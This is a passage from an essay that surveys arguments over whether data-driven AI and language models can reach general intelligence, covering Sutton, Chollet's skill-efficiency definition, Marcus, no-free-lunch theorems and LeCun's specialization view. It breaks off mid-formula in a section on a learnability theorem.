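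Javed takes a middle position, that context can hold some of what an agent learns but the weights have to change too. He accepts that the makers of the coding tool Cursor have done a form of continual learning by collecting data from many users and then updating the model behind its autocomplete feature. But he objects that no single user can teach their own copy something specific.

### A quarter of intelligence

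People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models, so both interviewers asked Sutton whether these models were a case of it. He told Sequoia that they are both a positive and a negative example. Pretraining succeeded in using enormous computation to build a single system. But the internet is finite and the world is far bigger, so he expects reliance on human knowledge to eventually hold these systems back, as it did in chess and Go. His forecast will have been right if systems that learn mostly from experience overtake those that start from text.

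In the same interview he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and put their share at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He didn't say how he arrived at this figure, and it is best read as meaning an important part, but well under half. He had been harsher when speaking to Patel, describing language as a thin veneer and saying that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

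When AI companies run out of internet data, they plan to train on synthetic data, meaning examples that a program generates. Sequoia's Sonya Huang suggested that this was the kind of general method Sutton recommends, since more computation yields more data. Sutton called it "a big mistake". Javed gave one reason, which is that people still decide which synthetic data are worth having. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, you would first have to hire experts to work out what the right training data look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without them. Sutton's own reason is that a program that generates data is small, so the world it generates is small too. It will leave out details such as the wear in a robot's motors and what another person is thinking.

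Huang objected that some self-driving car makers train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and to fix it whenever the cars revealed an error on the road. He doesn't reject simulation, but thinks an agent should learn its own simulator from experience so that it can correct the errors itself.

Javed's reason rests on the labour of designing the data, so it will weaken if AI systems take over that work. Sutton's is more fundamental, but it doesn't apply everywhere. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker is a small program that verifies each step of a formal proof, yet it leaves out nothing that matters to whether the proof is valid.

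### The era of experience

The best example in Silver and Sutton's essay is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton distinguish this data, which improved as AlphaProof did, from synthetic data made by a fixed procedure, which a learner soon outgrows.

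David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton divide recent history into three periods. In the first, systems such as AlphaZero learned from experience inside simulators. They found new strategies in chess and Go, but their success did not extend from games with clear rules to open-ended problems. In the second, language models gained great breadth from human data but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the third period to combine breadth with discovery, as agents learn from long streams of their own experience and carry what they learn from one task to the next.

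Silver and Sutton argue that the agents' rewards would also have to change. At present, they say, a human expert typically judges a model's answer without seeing what it leads to. The expert might score a cake recipe just by reading it, whereas a "grounded" reward would come from baking the cake and asking the people who ate it. An expert who underrates an unusual recipe will train the model to avoid it, however good the cake would have been, so the expert's understanding limits what the model can discover. They extend this point to whole ways of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more practice at that kind of reasoning would not have led it to Newton's laws.

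The proposal lets the user choose the goals. Someone might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the formula if the user was unhappy with the results. This is only a sketch, and it relies on the user noticing if the measurements improve but their fitness doesn't.

Silver and Sutton's essay, published in April 2025, said that human data cannot capture new theorems and that systems would reach them by learning from their own attempts. This forecast has held up in one respect. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, credits reinforcement learning alongside pretraining and says that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But the systems that have reached new theorems this way started out as language models.

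Silver is now looking for a different approach. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence. In a podcast the previous April, he had said that language models were powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that going beyond that knowledge would take a different type of method.

### Whether text is a bad place to start

Patel had suggested to Sutton a compromise in which a system begins with text and then learns from experience. Starting with text has a practical benefit, because in reinforcement learning a system learns from its successes and so needs to succeed occasionally. Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long and that the model chooses each token from 50,000. A network with random weights would produce that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would have no successes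 to learn from. If a pretrained model gets it right once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes to reinforce.

*The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, similarly argues that people's writing contains the results of evolution and of a long cultural history, so a model that learns from it gets those results with much less computation. OpenMined estimated that repeating the process from scratch could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, counting the neural activity of every animal that contributed, while current models take about 10²⁶.

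The first number is extremely rough, and it applies to re-running evolution, which nobody, including Sutton, has proposed. Sutton wants people to design a good learning method, let an agent learn with it and then copy the agent, so that the next one can start from there. But the estimate exposes a difficulty with his squirrel example, because a squirrel is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. An artificial agent without that inheritance has to get the equivalent from somewhere. Designing it by hand would be uncomfortably close to the approach *The Bitter Lesson* warns against, and having the agent discover it may take a lot of computation.

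Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed, but he considers imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. That may be true of human minds, but it is a less convincing reason to do without culture when building a machine that should know medicine and law.

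When pressed, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should in principle work together, but that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who don't. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and beat its predecessor, supports his view, while AlphaProof, which used a hundred thousand human proofs, supports Patel's. Patel also passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's point that DeepMind's game-playing systems needed separate training for each game. Sutton replied that no one had been trying to build a single agent for all of them. He may well be right, but that means the breadth we have seen so far has come from text.

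Patel also replied that companies already train language models by reinforcement learning, and that one such model, which had won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton largely conceded this but said that mathematics is a special case. Its rules are known, so finding a proof is planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He had already drawn this distinction in 2025, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him, but they do show that "mimicking people" no longer describes everything these models learn to do.

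By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed, at least on Javed's side. He told Sequoia that people could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the one big disagreement was over letting models stop learning afterwards.

### Counting the components

Many researchers had doubts about scaling in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, published that March (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

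The question was about scaling up all current approaches, including language models, so someone who thought that a large model plus a better form of memory would be enough could have answered "unlikely". The survey was also taken before the results of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers on the association's panel were more specific about what was missing: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world.

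Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure such gaps. They define an AGI as a system that has at least the range of mental abilities of an educated adult and is at least as good at using them. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on which test scores tend to go together. Each ability makes up a tenth of the total score and is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The score excludes physical skills and specialized job knowledge.

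| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

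GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities one would most expect a model to learn from text. It scores only 28 of the other 70. This fits the view that text supplies only part of general intelligence. However, GPT-4 scored just 9 of those 70 points, so most of the improvement between the two models came in the abilities that text seems least suited to teach. Ten of the 19 new points were for sight and hearing, and seven were for reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

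Sutton would have predicted the zeros for long-term memory storage. This ability is taking in and keeping new information, such as the gist of a story or a correction from a user. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models on their project page, so the table doesn't show whether newer systems do better.

The totals depend heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally. A system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32%. Adding up points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Sutton would say that continual learning is essential, so a system without it is not 90% of the way to general intelligence, however strong its other abilities are.

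Another way to check for missing parts is to collect the tests people have proposed, as AGI Society did for Astra in September 2026. These include Turing's imitation game, psychological test batteries and the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a set of ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

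Astra's record against this list is uneven and incomplete. OpenAI had reported scores ranging from 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark, but nobody had directly tested the model on some of the other proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, and for a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Because of these gaps, no one could say in September whether Astra had all the parts, though a missing result isn't evidence that it lacked an ability.

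The lists also differ on what general intelligence includes. One includes making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

Such lists are useful for finding a specific weakness and seeing whether it shrinks. The rise from 0 to 7 in on-the-spot reasoning, for example, is evidence against the view that progress was confined to stored knowledge. The lists are less useful for measuring how much general intelligence a machine has. We can learn a lot about a person from a short memory test because people who do well on it also tend to remember things well in daily life. The theory behind the ten abilities rests on such correlations among humans, and we can't assume they hold in a machine that learned in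 a different way.

A list also can't show whether a missing part can be added to the parts we have. The zero for memory storage fits equally well with Patel's hope of adding lasting learning to a language model and with Sutton's belief that the field started in the wrong place. Javed has made a prediction that would help decide between these views. He doesn't think anyone could simply start updating an existing model with Oak Lab's methods, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. Developers would have to train a new foundation model from the beginning, though they could still train it on text.

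## The view that wide coverage is not intelligence

Sutton credits language models with up to a quarter of intelligence. Other critics don't count skills themselves as intelligence, however many a system has. They argue that a system with enough data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at any task, so its skills don't show how well it would do on a task nobody prepared it for.

The extreme case is a smaller version of Maudlin's lookup table. If a programmer types in a million questions with their correct answers, the program will get full marks on any exam made up of those questions, whether in law, medicine or French. Another million entries would let it pass more exams, but it still couldn't answer a question that isn't in the table. We therefore can't use a perfect score on the listed questions to judge how the program would do on others.

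Language models aren't such tables, since they can answer questions that nobody has asked before. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore considers a better table, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and returns its answer. This table handles small changes, and it learns, because every stored example extends what it can do. With enough examples it could play any video game well, since it would have stored a nearly identical screen for every screen that came up. But how far it can generalize depends on its measure of similarity, which stays the same however much data it holds. Given 37 + 49, it may find 37 + 48 and return 85.

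François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought in 2019 that the evidence put deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in the same class as this second table.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

When a person plays excellent chess, we infer that she is intelligent. Chollet thinks this is reasonable, because nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way. People in AI often complain that critics admire a skill until a computer has it and then say that it never took intelligence. Chollet answers that the intelligence was in the engineers who worked out how to build the chess program.

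François Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with data. A chatbot relies on built-in knowledge when an engineer has written a reply to every expected question. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, relied on data. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

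Chollet grades systems by how different a new situation can be from what they have met before:

| Degree of generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with nothing uncertain about them | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
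| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

He placed machine learning at the local degree for its whole history up to 2019, and doubted that even the most advanced systems had reached the next one.

For the higher degrees, a situation has to be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but its developer had already solved that type of puzzle and written the solution into the program. Testing a system on more tasks doesn't fix this if the developers know all the tasks in advance. For a language model, one could reasonably extend the requirement to everyone whose writing is in the training data, since they did some of the preparation too.

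### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much new skill a system gets out of what it knows at the start and what it learns along the way. Leaving out some weights, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

He measures all three quantities against the same yardstick, the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

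- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of that program that someone would still have to write if they already had the system in its initial state and the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. It is 0 if training covers everything the task will require, and close to 1 if training hardly helps.
- **Priors** are the share of the program that the system already contains before training on the task starts.
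- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step. Repeating something that it has already learned adds nothing. If it failed to take the information in the first time, the repetition counts again.

The full version multiplies each task's result by the skill reached and by how much we value that skill. It also lowers the result for a system that reaches the required level only some of the time.

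Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these ideas, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. Then −0.1 turns up and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The simplest summary of the past can discard something that matters later. (The successful program is, oddly enough, a small version of the similarity table that he uses to illustrate weak generalization.)

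As an invented example of the whole formula, suppose two systems each score 90% on the same 100 tasks. System A trained on a million examples of each task and system B on ten. The shortest adequate program for each task is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2.

| For each task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Score | 90% | 90% |
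| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 10 | 0.6 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.002 | 0.25 |

B's examples supply 60 useful bits each, or 600 in total, which is 0.6 of the program's length. A's examples average only a hundredth of a useful bit each, but a million of them supply 10,000 bits, or ten times the program's length. The total is that large because A learns slowly and needed much of the information repeated. A's difficulty is lower because a million examples leave little for it to work out. All the tasks here are alike, so the averages are the same as the bottom row, and B comes out more than a hundred times as intelligent. If both then had to learn a 101st task of the same sort from ten examples, B would probably do better.

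To know whether a system learns slowly, we have to know how well it would have done with fewer examples, not only how many it was given. If A had reached 90% after its first ten examples and learned nothing from the other 999,990, those 999,990 would not count as experience.

Language models are trained on trillions of tokens. Under Chollet's definition, if the system under test is the finished model, its pretraining belongs to the priors, and priors include only information relevant to the task. For a task unlike anything in the training data, that could be very little. A model that learned such a task from a few examples in its input would then score well on Chollet's measure, however much unrelated data it had been trained on. So the definition doesn't rule out intelligence in a language model, but under it a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence.

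Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests. He thinks a fair comparison tests systems with similar built-in knowledge on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, and determines which one needs less experience to reach a given level of skill.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

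Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had come to a similar conclusion through experiments. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes one from 1997, in which he trained small neural networks to copy a number from input to output. The numbers were in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and the networks saw only even numbers in training. They could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number. For 15 (1111 in binary), they typically gave 14 (1110), because the last digit had been 0 in every training example and they had learned to leave it at 0. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

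Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between examples but can't extrapolate beyond the region the examples cover. He saw the same weakness in the much bigger systems of 2017. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. On a reading comprehension test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted one distracting sentence into the passage.

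The even numbers fit "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last and write 0 there" equally well, so they don't show which rule is correct. People prefer the first rule because of their assumptions, so the experiment shows that those networks had different ones. More generally, Chollet points out that no system can learn from data without assumptions about it. He thinks people are born expecting a world of lasting objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and he recommended coding these expectations into general AI systems by hand.

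Marcus also wanted to build in explicit symbols for richer kinds of thinking. He called deep learning one tool among many, good at classifying images and sounds when data are plentiful but often unsatisfactory for such thinking. The one-line program f(x) = x copies odd numbers perfectly because x is a variable that can stand for any number. In a hybrid system, a neural network might recognize what is in a scene while a symbolic component applies rules to it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, gives this some recent support by showing that a symbolic program and a neural one solve more abstract puzzles together than either does alone. That is fairly weak evidence for hybrids in particular, since two solvers that make different mistakes usually do better together, whatever kind they are.

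Some of Marcus's claims from 2018 have not lasted. He wrote that deep learning lacked a way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. GPT-3 was using invented words after a single definition two years later. He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Present models answer questions like that routinely. (His own examples are probably in their training data by now.)

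### What they made of Astra

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests he designed around his definition. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, he was among those who reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of it before publication. The analysis defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which is Chollet's idea with humans as the standard. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game, but it reported that Astra had needed fewer on 96% of levels. It called this meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real situations don't.

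A month later, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated a much less favorable remark of his, that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said that in 2024, so it wasn't about Astra.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which he published on the day of the model's release and described as very tentative, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. While playing games, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded the objects, the rules and its plans. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

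Marcus is right to feel vindicated about the usefulness of symbols. Whether he was also right that people must build the symbolic machinery depends on where Astra's machinery came from, and he complained that outsiders don't know how the system works. If a neural network learned to write and use symbols through training, then learning from data supplied what he thought people had to add.

### Three replies

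One objection is that Chollet's conclusion follows from his definition. If intelligence means efficiency in acquiring skills, then skills alone don't show it, but that is no reason to accept the definition. The definition also has strange consequences. For example, a machine that could already do every task perfectly would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize to. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that our broad notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but agrees that the efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

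Chollet concedes much of this. He presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not the "one true" one, and mentions that one could also measure efficiency in computation, energy, time or risk. Others can define general intelligence by breadth and level instead. But the claim that high scores on familiar tasks are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones is about facts, not definitions, and it matters just as much whichever definition we use.

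Another reply is that we should in fact stop using it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate three assumptions that people make when they test AI for intelligence. Generality is the aim of having one system do many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks shows how capable a system is, and realism is the belief that a real underlying property called intelligence explains good performance. They keep only generality, which they define as

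G(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the mix of tasks that come up where people use the model. They would also look at how scores fall as tasks get harder, since one of two models with the same average might fail only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. Their practical reason is that a model's score on the ARC puzzles is a poor guide to whether people prefer its answers or how well it does everyday work.

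They illustrate the argument with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first tunes a robot for all three games and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and that robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the games and can't find one that fits their conflicting demands. But the first engineer's robot was tested only on games it had practised, and a critic like Chollet would want to see it try one it hadn't, such as tennis.

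The mathematical argument has the same problem. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on n tasks with m examples each, rather than on one task, shrinks the error in estimating a model's general performance by a factor of about √n, making it proportional to 1/√(nm). But an earlier step of their proof gives an error with two parts, one proportional to 1/√m and the other to 1/√n, and the second does not shrink as m grows. If a model's true scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2, then its average over 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.2/√100, or 0.02, even with unlimited examples of each. Testing on more tasks does improve the estimate, as they say, but only for further tasks drawn from the same mix, Q, whereas Chollet is asking about tasks from outside it.

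Their proposal seems right for someone choosing a model for known kinds of work. It partly fails as an objection to Chollet, because his definition compares the skill a system gains with the information it receives, and that comparison doesn't require a hidden property.

The most direct challenge to the critics is that wide coverage can meet their own standard. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, far more than there are tokens in any corpus, but the method for adding them fits on a page. A model with limited capacity therefore does better to learn the method than to store sums, and this advantage grows as its training data becomes more varied. Some of what it learns, such as breaking a problem into steps or inferring a rule from examples, would be useful on tasks that are in no corpus. Chollet's account of human evolution suggests something similar. He says our minds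 developed to solve specific problems in specific environments, yet turned out to be good for linear algebra and the piano.

He would answer that evolution selected for adaptability, while the training of a neural network rewards only correct predictions. That difference is real, but we can't infer from it what the training produces. Adding data to the similarity table doesn't make it generalize any further. Larger versions of GPT-3 tended to be better at using examples in their input, which at least suggests that language models are a different kind of system from the table.

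### What would prove each side wrong

Chollet's opinion of deep learning was a prediction, so evidence could refute it, unlike his definition of intelligence. It would be wrong if systems developed from deep learning could learn tasks across the whole human range with about as little experience as people need, when the tasks are new to both the systems and their developers. Astra's efficiency in the ARC games is evidence of this kind, but from one narrow setting.

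The idea that coverage produces transferable methods is wrong if more data keeps improving results on tasks similar to the training data but not on tasks unlike it. Dhar and colleagues would have to reconsider their view if models with broad and reliable scores kept failing at new kinds of work users gave them, and tests of learning efficiency had predicted which models would fail.

Marcus's case is harder to test, because both sides can count a network that learns to use symbols as evidence for their view. His claim that people have to supply the symbolic part would be wrong if a network learned to use symbols purely from training and proved robust on open-ended tasks. He has at least named ten tasks in advance, in a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI system that had succeeded at any of them.

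## Arguments that data-driven learning cannot reach general intelligence

Marcus could lose his bet, because a future system trained on data might do the tasks he named. Other critics argue that no such system can reach general intelligence, or that the successes so far give us no reason to expect that one will. Their arguments rest on mathematics or logic, so better test results would not necessarily refute them.

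### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published the first of his "no free lunch" theorems, on learning from labelled examples. He proved, roughly, that if every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods, including random guessing, do equally well on cases outside their training data.

For example, suppose you want to predict whether a neighbour will take an umbrella. You know whether each day is wet or dry, a weekday or a weekend, and in winter or summer, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of day. You have seen five of them. The neighbour took the umbrella on wet weekdays in both seasons, and left it at home on dry weekdays in both seasons and on dry summer weekends.

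You haven't yet seen a dry winter weekend, a wet summer weekend or a wet winter weekend. The neighbour could take the umbrella or leave it on each, so eight rules fit everything you have seen. Most people would guess that the neighbour takes the umbrella when it rains. This guess gets all three new cases right under one rule, two under three rules, one under another three, and none under the last. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct predictions out of 24, so if the eight rules are equally likely, the guess is right 50% of the time on average.

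Every other guess also scores 50%, because on each new kind of day the neighbour takes the umbrella under four of the rules and leaves it at home under four others. You would do just as well by predicting that from now on the neighbour will take the umbrella only when it is dry.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two ways of choosing between learning methods. Researchers often hold back some of their data and pick the method that predicts it best. A perverse researcher could instead pick the method that predicts it worst. Over all possible rules that could have generated the data, the second approach does better than the first as often as it does worse.

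The theorem applies to every learner, including the human brain, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in people. It therefore doesn't show that a general learner is impossible or that people must supply the right assumptions for each task. Wolpert treats all rules as equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world, and he concludes that a method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to.

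People who expect the neighbour to take the umbrella when it rains are assuming that simple rules are more likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, express this assumption as a prior. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule h, written K(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The prior makes the probability of a rule proportional to

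2^(−K(h))

so each extra bit halves it. In the table below, a rule's length is the number of words in its shortest formula, and each word counts as one bit to keep the numbers simple. "Xor" means one or the other but not both.

| Shortest rule for taking the umbrella | Dry winter weekend | Wet summer weekend | Wet winter weekend | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | no | yes | yes | 1 | 74% |
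| rain and not weekend | no | no | no | 4 | 9% |
| rain or (weekend and winter) | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 5% |
| rain xor (weekend and winter) | yes | yes | no | 5 | 5% |
| rain and (winter or not weekend) | no | no | yes | 6 | 2% |
| rain and not (weekend and winter) | no | yes | no | 6 | 2% |
| rain xor (weekend and (rain or winter)) | yes | no | no | 7 | 1% |
| rain xor (weekend and (rain xor winter)) | yes | no | yes | 7 | 1% |

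All eight rules are still possible, but the guess that the neighbour takes the umbrella when it rains now has an expected score of 86%, and the opposite guess scores 14%. (A real code would need about three bits per word, which would favour the first rule even more.)

This helps only if the world tends to follow simple rules and the learner also favors simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues give evidence for both. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets well below the size random labels would need, which would be practically impossible if the labels had no pattern.

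To test the networks' own biases, they turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. A network designed for photographs learned to make good predictions from these images, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They also gave GPT-3 number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights, which favoured simple, repetitive sequences too.

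A preference for simple rules also limits how badly a learner can be misled. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than about

√[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 6 percentage points. But the formula applies only when the new cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't help with Chollet's question about unfamiliar tasks.

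Wolpert had already answered this kind of argument. He says a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems will come up, so results that depend on it are consistent with his theorem. He is right, and Goldblum and colleagues can accept this. They argue that one broad assumption seems to suit a great many real tasks, so people don't need to build in a new one for each.

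How far that holds is an empirical question. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, the networks learned a different rule from the one people find simple. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and so cannot run many short programs that would generalize well.

### Whether people are general

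Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks general intelligence is a confused goal. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized.

He and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They think that evolution made us good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They dispute the common claim that human intelligence is general because a person can specialize in anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs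 that are not especially hard to write, and we call him good at chess because other people are worse.

They also use the no free lunch theorem to argue that a definition of AGI covering every computable task is not feasible, because a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They say a definition covering only what humans can do is feasible but should not be called "general".

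Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he thinks that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess in the first place. (He doesn't think that this settles how general AI systems are. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in January that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.)

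Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is certainly true. Almost all possible rules with 30 yes-or-no inputs have no pattern, so each can be stated only as a table of 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, which no person could learn.

But this shows only that people are not universal. "General" can be a matter of degree, like "tall". We can say which of two buildings is taller even though neither is as tall as a building could be. A person who can learn to cook, drive and speak Portuguese is more general than a chess program, even though both would fail at nearly all possible rules, most of which have no pattern and are no use to anybody.

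Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, as well as useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Most people would probably call such a system AGI, so the dispute is largely about the name. They also support learning from data. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson and recommend self-supervised learning, the family of methods that includes pretraining on text.

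They do have two objections to the way language models work. One is that a system that concentrates on a single task will usually beat one that divides its resources among many. For example, they don't expect a system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry to match AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that only predicts protein shapes. But they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common.

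The other objection is that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, LeCun's formula for the probability that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is entirely right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, so it doesn't apply to a model that checks its work and corrects its mistakes.

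### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample pairs consisting of a situation and something a human did in it. She has to find a program that behaves in a similar way. They make her job easier than it would be in reality:

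- Her data contain no errors or bias.
- She may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory.
- Her method has to succeed only some of the time, and the program has to be only slightly better than chance.

The last condition says that, for a situation s drawn at random, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

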